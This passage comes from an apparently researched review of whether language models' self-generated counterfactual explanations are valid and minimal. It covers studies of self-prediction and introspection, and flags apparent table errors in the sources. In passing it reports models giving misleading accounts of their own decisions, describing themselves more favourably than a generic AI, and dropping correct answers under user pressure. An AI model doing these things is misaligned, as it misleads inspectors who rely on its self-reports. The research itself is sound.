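### Checking the claim in the same conversation

Leaving the earlier exchange visible had the largest effect in mathematics. Mistral Small's score rose from 0% to 86%, and Gemma 2 27B's rose from 6% to 85%. In the second check, the model could see which answer the researchers had asked it to produce. The revised problems were the same in both checks, so the rise did not come from better SCEs.

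Most of these successes give an inspector false confirmation. None of Mistral Small's SCEs in mathematics worked in a fresh conversation, so all of the 86% that passed in the original conversation were misleading. For Gemma 2 27B, at most 6 of every 85 that passed could have been valid, so at least 93% were misleading. The problem also arises on the income task, where Mistral Small passed 99% of the time in the original conversation and 53% in a fresh one, so at least 46% of its SCEs were falsely confirmed.

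Keeping the earlier exchange visible raised the score in 25 of the table's 42 combinations of model and task, lowered it in 13 and left it the same in 4. The reasoning model's score on film reviews fell from 92% to 54%, so an inspector checking in the same conversation would often reject a valid SCE. Both Llama models scored lower on four of the six tasks when the exchange was visible, while Mistral Small scored higher on all six.

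Dehghanighobadi and colleagues interpret the changes as a flaw in the models' reasoning, because the earlier exchange should be irrelevant to the new question. They do not establish why the exchange helps in some cases and hurts in others. This may be because the conversation contains both the model's original answer and the target, and models differ in which they tend to repeat.

The inspector cannot correct for this by adjusting the result up or down, since its direction depends on the model and the task. A fresh conversation avoids the problem and takes only a few seconds more.

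Keeping the earlier exchange in context may help while the model is still writing the SCE. Kalyvas and colleagues compared giving the model the text and target answer in a separate request with asking for the SCE in the same dialogue as its original decision. They tested ten models on two tasks, and the single dialogue produced the higher flip rate in 12 of the 20 comparisons. They describe this dialogue as including only the decision and the writing of the SCE, so the result doesn't conflict with the advice to run the final check outside it.

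### Asking for reasons first

An SCE might improve if the model identifies its reasons before editing. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried this with every model and task. They first asked the model to list the words, phrases or sentences that had led to its original answer, then told it to change only those, as little as possible.

At temperature 0, validity was lower than with the plain request in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and task. In the 70 scenarios, it fell for all seven models, and Llama 3.3 dropped from 90% to 47%. On the income task, Gemma 2 27B dropped from 100% to 46%.

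The preprint highlights one striking improvement, by Mistral Small in mathematics, but this result is doubtful. At temperature 0, the table gives the model a validity of 74% in a fresh conversation and 1% with the earlier exchange visible, the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. At temperature 0.5, it scored 1% and 67%, so the two figures may have been swapped in the temperature 0 table. Every other model that gave its reasons first had a validity of 10% or below in mathematics in a fresh conversation at temperature 0. At 0.5, only Mistral 7B exceeded 10%, scoring 45% in a fresh conversation and 3% with the exchange visible, again the reverse of the usual pattern.

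The flip rate also fell in Kalyvas and colleagues' study, although the edits there became smaller. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' experiment, the edits generally became smaller for the 70 scenarios but larger for sentence pairs.

The decline has at least two plausible causes. The list may omit something that influenced the decision, in which case the model has ruled out the edit that would have worked. The instruction to make minimal changes may also lead the model to stop editing too early. The experiments changed the list and the instruction at the same time, so they cannot show which mattered more. Either way, an SCE that begins with a sensible list of reasons may look more trustworthy to an inspector while being less likely to be valid.

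### Larger and newer models

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The tasks used film reviews and sentence pairs, and each had only two possible answers.

Larger models did much better. Across all settings, the correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect relationship. After accounting for the task, model family and type of request, Kalyvas and colleagues estimated that each doubling in size added 12 percentage points to the flip rate.

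The flip rate cannot keep growing at this pace, because it cannot exceed 100% and the roughly six doublings from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters already correspond to a gain of more than 70 points. The estimate is an average within the range tested and provides little information about a model ten times larger.

Model size correlated much more weakly with how much of the original text the edits kept (0.32 for closeness and 0.16 for semantic similarity), so larger models did not succeed simply by rewriting more. Size had a correlation of 0.78 with ESMP, the share of edits inside passages that people had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions.

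The data don't establish that conclusion, because a larger model may just be better at imitating how people judge and edit reviews. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to find cases where the model decides differently from people and check whether its SCEs follow the model's reasons or the human ones.

Whether larger models do better is also disputed. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues state that smaller models tended to produce valid SCEs more often, but larger models did so in most of the comparisons in their table.

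It is unclear how well these rates apply to the models people use now. The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models were already well behind the most capable models when Kalyvas and colleagues published. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested no proprietary models and left larger reasoning models, such as the full version of DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, for future work. More capable models would probably do better in mathematics, where some failures were calculation errors, but improvement is less certain for decisions that depend on many features. In experiments with tabular data, Mayne and colleagues found that models easily produced valid SCEs by making large changes, but struggled to produce SCEs that were both valid and minimal.

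### Asking again after a failure

All of these rates measure a single attempt. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl et al. (2025) also found that SCEs do not always change the model's prediction, but they treat this as a problem that repetition can solve. They generate several candidate SCEs at a high temperature, so that the candidates differ, and give each one back to the model to check whether its prediction changes. They also provide a formula for estimating how many attempts are needed.

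A simplified calculation shows why the starting rate matters. If each attempt has a probability p of being valid, and the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent and validity is 84%, the chance that two attempts both fail is under 3%. At a validity of 13%, the best score in mathematics, it takes 22 attempts to bring the chance that all of them fail below 5%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a model that misinterprets a particular problem may fail on it every time.

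Most of this method's success comes from checking the results. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature to 0.5 without a check left validity in mathematics between 0% and 15%, about the same as before. Even with repeated attempts, Randl et al. report that their method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a widely used technique that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. They conclude that counterfactuals can help people understand a model's reasoning once a check has removed the invalid ones. By contrast, they suggest that when a model picks out the parts of the input that supposedly mattered, its selection is a guess based on its training data.

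## Can models find the smallest change that alters their decision?

On the evidence so far, models can rarely find the smallest change that alters their decision. Mayne and colleagues found that models nearly always named a change that altered their decision when they were free to name a large one. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually named one that was too small to work.

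### Why the researchers used small tables

Researchers can find the smallest change that would alter each of a model's decisions by asking it about every possible input, which maps its entire decision boundary. Mayne and colleagues kept this feasible by building each input from two to four facts, each with a few permitted values.

There were three tasks:

- Income: the model reads a person's age (17 to 96) and education (24 levels, from no schooling to a doctorate) and predicts whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year in the United States in 2018. This gives 80 × 24 = 1,920 inputs.
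- House prices: the model reads a house's floor area (500 to 10,000 square feet, in steps of 500) and its number of bedrooms (1 to 5), bathrooms (1 to 4) and floors (1 to 4). It predicts whether the house cost more than $1.5 million in 2015. This gives 20 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 1,600 inputs.
- Heart disease: the model predicts from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol whether a patient has heart disease, for the 1,936 possible patients described earlier.

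The test compares each SCE with the model's own predictions, so it would work even if the model were badly wrong about American house prices.

The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two open models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The two R1-trained models and o3 are reasoning models. The researchers ran Claude with its reasoning mode off.

After each prediction, the researchers asked the model to revise the data so that it would have chosen the other option. One version of the request asked only for this. The other, sent in a separate copy of the conversation, asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, told the model to go just past its own decision boundary, and explained how to calculate Gower's distance. Both versions listed the permitted values, so that each SCE would be an input the model had already judged. Each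 model made 5,456 predictions and wrote two SCEs for each prediction.

The drawback of a complete table is that unlikely cases, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate or a 500-square-foot house with five bedrooms and four bathrooms, count as much in the averages as the cases an inspector would normally ask about.

The table below gives three percentages for each model and task, rounded to whole numbers: validity with the plain request, then validity and exact matches when the model is asked for the smallest change.

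| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 / 50 / 32 | 100 / 15 / 10 | 100 / 32 / 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 / 15 / 9 | 100 / 10 / 7 | 100 / 25 / 11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 89 / 11 / 4 | 92 / 13 / 12 | 94 / 34 / 19 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 93 / 10 / 4 | 78 / 21 / 13 | 91 / 25 / 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 67 / 21 | 100 / 18 / 10 | 100 / 23 / 10 |
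| GPT-4.1 | 99 / 52 / 31 | 100 / 19 / 11 | 100 / 19 / 10 |
| o3 | 100 / 50 / 26 | 100 / 40 / 24 | 100 / 32 / 18 |

### With a free hand, models overshoot

With the plain request, validity was at least 89% in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and task. R1-Distill-Qwen 32B scored 89% on the income task, although about two-thirds of its SCEs had failed on the census descriptions that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used. One likely reason for the difference is that the income task lists the possible values of its two features, so a model can easily choose an extreme one.

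The models chose extreme values. All of o3's SCEs were valid, but their mean excess distance was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease, where 1 is the distance between opposite corners of the table. Gower's distance is an average over the features, so on income, which has two features, 0.16 is equivalent to getting the education level right and overshooting the age by about 26 years. On heart disease, which has four, 0.50 is equivalent to moving two features across their entire range unnecessarily.

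When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the table 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. In the heart disease data, 34% of its SCEs were one of the two extreme patients. The researchers did not see this in the income data, perhaps because a higher age does not always go with higher pay, but models still repeated certain answers. To reach an income above $50,000, Llama 3.3 often made the person 30 to 50 years old with a bachelor's degree, whatever the original person's details.

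A model can give valid answers by always choosing "the largest house", without knowing where the boundary is, so exact matches are more informative than validity. With the plain request, exact matches averaged 2.89% over all models and tasks, and nearly all of them came from the income task. On house prices, five of the seven models produced none.

The plain request did not ask for a small change, so a model that overshoots still follows it, but its answer can mislead an inspector. Suppose a model values a hypothetical house of 3,000 square feet, with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, below $1.5 million, but would value it above that figure at 4,500 square feet with nothing else changed. If the SCE is the largest house in the table, the inspector will probably conclude that only a mansion gets the higher valuation, and will wrongly expect the lower one for a 6,000-square-foot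 house with the same rooms.

### Asked for the smallest change, they usually fall short

An inspector who notices this problem might ask the model for the smallest change instead. Asking for this cut average validity from 97.14% to 36.30% on income, from about 96% to 20% on house prices, and from about 98% to 27% on heart disease.

Mayne and colleagues illustrate the two patterns with a 65-year-old who left school after sixth grade and whose income the model predicts is below $50,000. When the model can make any change, it turns the person into a 35-year-old with a bachelor's degree, which is more than enough to alter its prediction. When asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, it lowers only the age, to 55, and the prediction stays the same.

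The valid SCEs were now very close to the boundary. For o3, their mean excess distance was about 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 on the three tasks. Exact matches rose to an average of 14.9% across all models and tasks, with a maximum of 31.5% for Gemma 2 on income. On average, about 72% of SCEs did not change the decision, and the other 13% changed it but went slightly too far.

Models may produce even the exact matches with little information about their own decision boundaries. The smallest possible edit in the house-price task is 500 square feet of floor area. A model with no information about its boundary that always added or removed 500 square feet would succeed only with houses already one step from the boundary, but every success would be an exact match with an excess distance of 0. R1-Distill-Qwen 32B had similar results on this task, where 12.8% of its SCEs were valid and 11.6% were exact matches.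 Mayne and colleagues explain their overall results in much the same way, saying that the models made small edits, which worked when the original input happened to lie near the boundary.

This time the inspector makes the opposite mistake. If the model answers that 3,500 square feet would have been enough for the invented house, the inspector will wrongly expect the higher valuation at both 3,500 and 4,000. The inspector will also think the decision was a close call. In the heart disease case, a clinician might plan treatment around a slight drop in blood pressure, believing it would change the model's prediction when it would not.

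Mayne and colleagues call this pattern a trade-off between validity and minimality. A model that could accurately locate its own decision boundary would score well on both, since the smallest change that alters its decision is also valid. The trade-off arises because a model that can't locate the boundary accurately must either make a larger change than necessary or risk making one that is too small. The experiments compare only two kinds of request, so they don't show what a model would do if asked for, say, a modest change that it is confident will work.

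### Does the result depend on the measure, the wording or the temperature?

The models might have been minimizing a measure of distance other than Gower's. To check this, Mayne and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.3 with three other measures. Two scale each feature by how much it varies, as Wachter and colleagues did with the law students' grades. The third compares embeddings of the written descriptions. Under all four measures, validity was 100% with the plain request and between 12% and 15% with the request for the smallest change, while excess distance was several times larger with the plain request.

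The table that reports this check contains a mistake. Its caption names the house-price task, but its row for Gower's distance is identical to Llama 3.3's results on income. For the smallest change, that row gives a validity of 15.21% and an excess distance of 0.0305, while the house-price results are 10.31% and 0.0099. Either the caption names the wrong task or the row comes from a different experiment. The pattern is the same in both tasks, so the conclusion probably still holds, but the table's four rows may not be comparable.

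To test whether the wording of the requests affected the results, the researchers had o3 write twenty versions of each request and gave them to Llama 3.3 on the house-price task. The results hardly changed, and none of the wordings produced SCEs that were both valid and minimal. But the new versions were close paraphrases. For the plain request, o3 had to keep the order of the instructions, the list of permitted values and the demand for an answer in a fixed format with no other words. The test makes it unlikely that one unlucky phrase caused the failure, but it is weaker evidence about requests that approach the task differently.

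Both checks used only Llama 3.3, which had the lowest average validity of the seven models when asked for the smallest change. Claude's counterfactuals were valid 67% of the time on income, and its results might be more or less sensitive to wording.

The main experiment used a temperature of 0 for every model except o3, which runs only at 1. The researchers repeated it at 1 for the other six models, and some scores moved noticeably. Under the request for the smallest change, Gemma 2's validity on income fell from 50% to 37%, and Claude's on house prices rose from 18% to 25%. None of these shifts came close to closing the gap between the two requests.

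### Do more capable models do better?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on this task, and no benefit from reasoning before answering. Gemma 2, the smallest of the models whose size is public, had the most exact matches on income, just ahead of GPT-4.1 and well ahead of o3. The two R1-trained models, which reason before answering, had the fewest.

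Greater ability may help a little, though. Mayne and colleagues regard o3 as the most capable of the seven models, and averaged over the three tasks it came first both for exact matches (23%) and for validity when asked for the smallest change (41%). On house prices, its validity was nearly double that of the next best model. But seven models are too few to tell whether ability helps, and Gemma 2's second place for exact matches, at 19%, counts against any simple trend.

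Kalyvas and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong relationship between model size and flip rate on film reviews and sentence pairs. The disagreement is partly due to the difference between size and general ability, but it has other sources too.

One difference between the studies is the range of model sizes. The models that Kalyvas and colleagues tested start at 1 billion parameters, and the largest gains came among the small ones. With film reviews and the basic request, the flip rate of the Qwen models rose from 17% at 1.5 billion parameters to 92% at 32 billion, but only to 94% at 72 billion. With sentence pairs, it fell from 95% at 32 billion to 94% at 72 billion. The four open models in Mayne and colleagues' study have between 27 and 70 billion parameters, almost entirely within the range where the Qwen results had levelled off.

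This cannot be the whole explanation. A flip rate of 92% leaves little room for improvement, but the larger open models in the table study did no better than the smaller ones even though validity of 10% to 30% left plenty.

The type of input probably matters more. Reversing the verdict of a film review requires knowledge of the words people use for praise and blame, which larger models have learned better. Finding the smallest sufficient change in a table of house data requires knowledge of the model's own threshold, such as whether its valuation switches at 4,000 square feet or at 4,500. General knowledge about houses is enough to determine whether to increase or decrease the area, but not by how much.

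The two studies also use different definitions of "minimal". For Kalyvas and colleagues, it means keeping most of the original text. In one of their sample exchanges, a review calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience, and the model's counterfactual calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Only a few words have changed, but the opinion has gone from one extreme to the other, and nobody checked whether replacing "dull" alone would have been enough. The equivalent in a table would be lowering a patient's blood pressure from 180 to 110 without checking whether a smaller drop would change the decision. The high flip rates of the large models in the text study are therefore closer to what Mayne and colleagues found with the plain request, where most models gave valid counterfactuals nearly every time, than to their results for the smallest change. Larger models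 may well be better at changing the decision in ordinary text, but the text study did not measure whether they are better at finding the smallest change that does so.

### Are the results out of date?

All seven models date from April 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several generations of more capable ones. No replication on later models was known as of October 2026, so the figures above may not hold for current models.

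The closest evidence on a later model comes from *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, in which Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. They did not ask it for counterfactuals. In one experiment, the model read 60 labelled points with two features each, predicted the labels of other points, and stated the rule it had used. The researchers then drew the boundary that the rule implied. They did this for 20 datasets with boundaries of different shapes, such as circles and spirals.

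In six of the 20 cases, both the predictions and the stated rule matched the true pattern. In four, the predictions largely matched it but the rule, though plausible-sounding, did not. In the other ten, neither matched. The four mixed cases matter most because they show a 2026 model drawing roughly the right boundary while describing a different one. The ten failures are less informative because Garnelo and Czarnecki compared the rule with the true pattern and not directly with the model's predictions, so the model may have described its own mistaken boundary correctly. They also judged the matches by eye.

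Every model overshot less on income, which has two features, than on the tasks with four, and Mayne and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of features may be the reason. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude Opus 4.6 became less accurate as they added columns to a table, even when the extra columns only recombined information already in the table, while eight conventional statistical methods held steady or improved. Learning a pattern from examples is a different task from finding one's own decision boundary, but if the same difficulty affects both, tests with so few features overstate how well models do the second. Mayne and colleagues expect worse results on realistic data with more features.

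One experiment also gives reason to expect improvement. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, using edits whose effects had already been measured. Both predicted these effects substantially better than the base model. Predicting the effect of a given edit is easier than finding the smallest edit that changes the decision, but a model that could reliably judge each candidate edit could search step by step for the point where its decision changes.

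## Why do models misjudge what would change their decisions?

The most likely reason is that models cannot reliably predict their own answers to changed inputs. Mayne and colleagues reached this view largely by elimination, separately examining three things a model needs to find the smallest change that alters its decision: a stable decision boundary, a correct way to compare the sizes of changes, and an accurate idea of what it would decide after each one. Problems with the first two could not explain most of the failures, and limited evidence suggests that models are weak at the third.

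### Is the boundary too unstable to find?

A language model may answer the same question differently if the wording changes slightly. If its prediction for a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree varied from one conversation to the next, there would be no fixed "smallest change" that alters the prediction, and it would be unfair to count it as an error when the model failed to find one.

To check this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the income question, then gave them to Llama 3.3 at a temperature of 1 to encourage variation. Llama's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the decision boundary. Of the SCEs that had originally failed, 91.4% also failed under all 50 versions.

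This test is lenient, since one success in 50 was enough to remove an SCE from that count. When Llama 3.3 was asked for the smallest change on this task, about 15% of its SCEs were valid. Counting every SCE that worked under at least one version as valid would raise this only to about 22.5%.

The result covers one model and one task. Instability may explain more of o3's failures, because o3 runs only at a temperature of 1 and more of its SCEs were close to the decision boundary, where Llama's predictions were least stable.

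### Can models compare the sizes of changes?

A model might also know its decision boundary but miscalculate which change is smallest. Mayne and colleagues explained Gower's distance to each model and asked which of four randomly chosen alternatives was closest to a given house. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Over 1,000 trials, o3 was right every time and the two R1-trained models at least 98% of the time. The other four models, which did not reason before answering, were right between 58% and 72% of the time.

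Poor arithmetic may therefore hold back the weaker models, but it cannot be the main problem. R1-Distill-Qwen 32B chose the closest house in 98.65% of trials, yet only 13% of its smallest-change SCEs for house prices were valid. Errors in measuring distance would not explain this failure either, because a model that could locate its decision boundary but measured distance badly would still produce valid changes, though larger than necessary. These models mostly produced changes that left their decisions the same.

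Random alternatives usually differ a lot, so choosing between them is easier than choosing between two small edits. The researchers therefore also read the reasoning R1-Distill-Llama 70B wrote as it produced SCEs, and report that it calculated distance correctly in every case they reviewed. In one example in their appendix, however, the model calculates that reducing a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet covers 500/9,500 of the range, or 0.0526, but doesn't divide by the number of features, four, which would give 0.0132. It leaves out this step for every option, so it still ranks them correctly.

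### Do models try to predict themselves?

Mayne and colleagues then looked for self-prediction, where the model tries to work out what it would answer. They read 30 randomly selected pieces of reasoning by R1-Distill-Llama 70B on the house-price task and found no explicit attempt. The model often referred to the boundary as if it belonged to another model that it couldn't examine, and it relied on general ideas, for example that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price.

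Thirty examples are enough to suggest that explicit self-prediction is rare for this model and task. If it occurred in more than about 10% of cases, a random sample of 30 would probably have included at least one. But the model could have predicted its own answers without saying so, since written reasoning may not show everything that determines an answer. Four of the seven models wrote no reasoning.

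A model that talks about houses instead of itself is also not necessarily making a mistake. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) mention a philosophical view that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. In the same way, a model could predict its own valuation of a 4,000-square-foot house by valuing the house. This would work if its valuation while writing the SCE matched the one it would make in a fresh conversation.

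The researchers next gave the model a six-step prompt for doing something close to this. The prompt asked it to propose a revised house, imagine seeing that house in a new conversation, predict its own answer, and check whether this differed from its original decision. If it did, the model was to try a smaller change, and if not, a larger one. It had to repeat this for at least five houses and return the one closest to the original that it predicted would change its decision. If only floor area varied and the model's predictions were accurate, five well-chosen checks would be enough to locate the boundary among the 20 permitted values.

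The prompt made almost no difference. Validity rose from 21.44% to 23.34%, or about 30 more successes among 1,600 houses, while excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. Raising the temperature to 1 had lowered the same model's validity by almost as much, to 19.8%.

This suggests that the model can't predict itself well even when told to try, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Mayne and colleagues saw that the predictions were often wrong but did not measure how often. They also report that the model followed the six steps well, but in the example they print, it compares the sizes of four changes and predicts its answer for only one. The model settles on a house of 9,500 square feet in its reasoning, but the final answer printed below is a house of 2,000 square feet. That answer is identical to the one in another printed example, so it may be a copying error. They tested only one model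 this way, not o3, which had done best on the original task.

### Predicting a decision without one piece of information

To produce an SCE, a model must find a suitable change and predict its effect. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) specified the change themselves, so they tested only the prediction. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, what each would have decided about a person if it had not known the person's race and gender.

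The researchers adapted an existing dataset into 65 scenarios, such as a decision on a loan or a promotion, in which "yes" favoured the person. They wrote each scenario for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, which gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a version of each scenario that left out race and gender and used "they" for the person. The model's answer to this version shows what it actually decides without that information.

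Each answer's score is its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The table gives the average gap between the model's answer and its answer to the version without race and gender, so a perfect prediction would score 0.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
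| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer a rewritten version without them, with the original still visible | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Asking the models to imagine not knowing took them further from the truth than giving no instruction. A gap of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by almost 4, and a gap of 5.46 by about 235.

In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men by default, but favoured women by a larger margin when asked to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender. It may have overcorrected for a bias it expected to have. On average, the instructions reduced the differences between groups, but did not recover the decisions the model would have made if it really had not known.

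These gaps do not show how many decisions would have changed, because a model that is almost certain of "yes" can have its log-odds move a long way without changing its answer. The instruction to imagine not knowing also made both models more likely to say "yes", so part of the gap may come from the wording rather than from a failed prediction.

The last row of the table suggests that context left over from earlier in the conversation is a cause that the three tests by Mayne and colleagues did not isolate. The model had the correct changed input and only had to answer the question, but the original version was still in the conversation, and its answers remained far from those it gave in a fresh one. A model writing an SCE can likewise see the original input, its original decision and the decision the inspector has asked for. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that such context strongly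 affects a model's answers. Even a model that carefully re-judged each candidate might therefore get a different result from the one it would give in a fresh conversation.

Christian and Mazor also let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked to answer as if it did not know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 did so 35% of the time. Its questions never stated either, although 18% revealed gender through pronouns, so it could usually identify what to remove. When the researchers gave the models the answer from a copy that had seen a properly edited scenario, both models mostly adopted it, and the gap became smaller than it was with no instruction.

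### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

Some experiments have found that models can predict their own behavior, at least after training. In the best known, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about their answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to give the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

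Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could predict its own behaviour accurately without having special knowledge of itself, since an outsider might learn the same patterns. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

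In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by training it further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had partly shifted with the change.

The researchers suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and uses that to work out the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. If so, the decisions in SCE tests should be among the easier ones to predict, because they are often a single word.

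But the self-advantage disappeared on the task most like an SCE. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour about as well, with 76.5% accuracy.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work by Laine and colleagues, who found that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could predict their own outputs fairly well. But when two rules fitted a situation equally well, every model they tested was barely better than chance at predicting which one it would follow. A decision boundary is a rule of this kind, since many thresholds for blood pressure or floor area would be reasonable.

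Researchers disagree about what the self-advantage means even where it exists. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences in training data or learning tendencies could alone make one model better at predicting itself than another model is. Testing each pair in both directions rules out greater capability as the explanation, but the advantage could still arise because any model resembles itself more than it resembles another.

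Singh and colleagues accept that a model simulating its own decisions would use information outsiders lack, but argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. This requirement matters for claims about self-awareness but much less for SCEs, since a model that simulated its decisions accurately would serve an inspector well even without any insight into how it made them.

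The self-advantage may not always require special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compared about ten models on 796 items without training them in self-prediction. The tasks included predicting a particular word of their own answer and predicting which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations help others predict it more than other models' explanations do. But the comparison in *Me, Myself, and π* is small and open to the same objection about resemblance, and none of its tasks required models to predict what would change a decision.

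### A theory of AI models in general

A larger test on newer models found almost no special self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did certain things, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and how this varied between situations. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. They used nine sets of tests and nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

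Models' predictions of their own behaviour were scored by correlation, where 1 means that the model correctly predicted how its behaviour rises and falls across situations and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.04 when models had only a description of the situations and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But asking about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions gave 0.28, and averaging what other models said about themselves gave 0.35. Frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

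One of the nine sets was DiscrimEval, the source of the loan and hiring scenarios on which Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested SCEs. Models differed more on these decisions than on most of the other tests, so there was plenty of variation that self-knowledge could have captured. Even so, the correlation was −0.11 when models were given a description and 0.26 when they were given the exact questions, the same as when they were asked about AI agents in general.

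These predictions were of average rates, whereas an SCE concerns a single decision. Still, the finding is consistent with the house-price task, where general knowledge was enough to produce a valid SCE but not to locate the model's own threshold.

Some changes that matter would be hard to guess from any general theory. *Would this change your answer?* reports that Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short piece of code. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

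Blandfort and Pawar also found that models gave rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. A model might therefore fail to say that changing an applicant's race would have changed its hiring decision because it tends to describe itself favourably, and not only because it cannot predict the effect.

### Does training give models a reason to learn this?

Mayne and colleagues suggest that models predict their own behavior poorly because training doesn't penalize them for getting it wrong. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text, most of which is about the outside world. Later stages reward it for good answers, including answers it reaches after long reasoning. No stage compares what the model says it would do in another conversation with what it does there.

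The argument is plausible but incomplete, because models often acquire abilities that nobody rewarded directly. In one small example, Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with words assigned at random from a list of 50. Afterwards, the model was better at saying what its first word would be, although it had never been trained on that question. A sufficiently capable model might likewise learn to predict its own behavior as a by-product of ordinary training.

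Clear evidence that models with only ordinary training predict the effects of changes on their own decisions better than equally informed outsiders do would count against the argument. The results from Naphade and colleagues weakly suggest that they do, but the near-baseline scores that Binder and colleagues found before additional training, and the larger study of newer models, suggest that they don't.

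The argument would also be weaker if rewarding accurate self-prediction did not help, but so far it has. The models in *Would this change your answer?* improved on kinds of prompt that were not in their training, and *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that training makes models better at telling whether a piece of information influenced their answer. It tests for influence by removing the information, sampling four new answers, and checking how often the original answer still appears.

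However, success after training does not prove that a lack of training caused the original failures. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the model partly learned to describe how it had behaved before training. The gains also did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. A model may also learn which edits tend to affect models in general, as GPT-4o apparently did when it predicted as well as Llama when Llama's decisions would change.

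A more direct test would be to train a model to predict its answers to changed inputs, then ask it for the smallest change that alters its decision. If its predictions became accurate but its SCEs did not improve, poor self-prediction could not be the main obstacle, and the training argument would no longer explain the failures.

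## How can a reader's picture of the model be tested?

Giving a model the changed input from its own SCE tests one claim about one input, but not what an inspector who has read an explanation expects the model to do on other inputs. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested those expectations by comparing a reader's predictions on test counterfactuals with the model's actual answers.

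In the main example, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. A reader will infer that GPT-4 would also answer yes if asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answers no. The explanation has given the reader a wrong mental model of GPT-4, whether or not pork is actually hard to find in Casablanca.

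All the explanations in the study, including this one, are ordinary rationales, which give reasons for an answer. Madsen and colleagues describe the study as one of "counterfactual self-explanations", but it contains no SCEs, so its results do not show how often SCEs mislead people.

### From an explanation to a score

The procedure has four steps:

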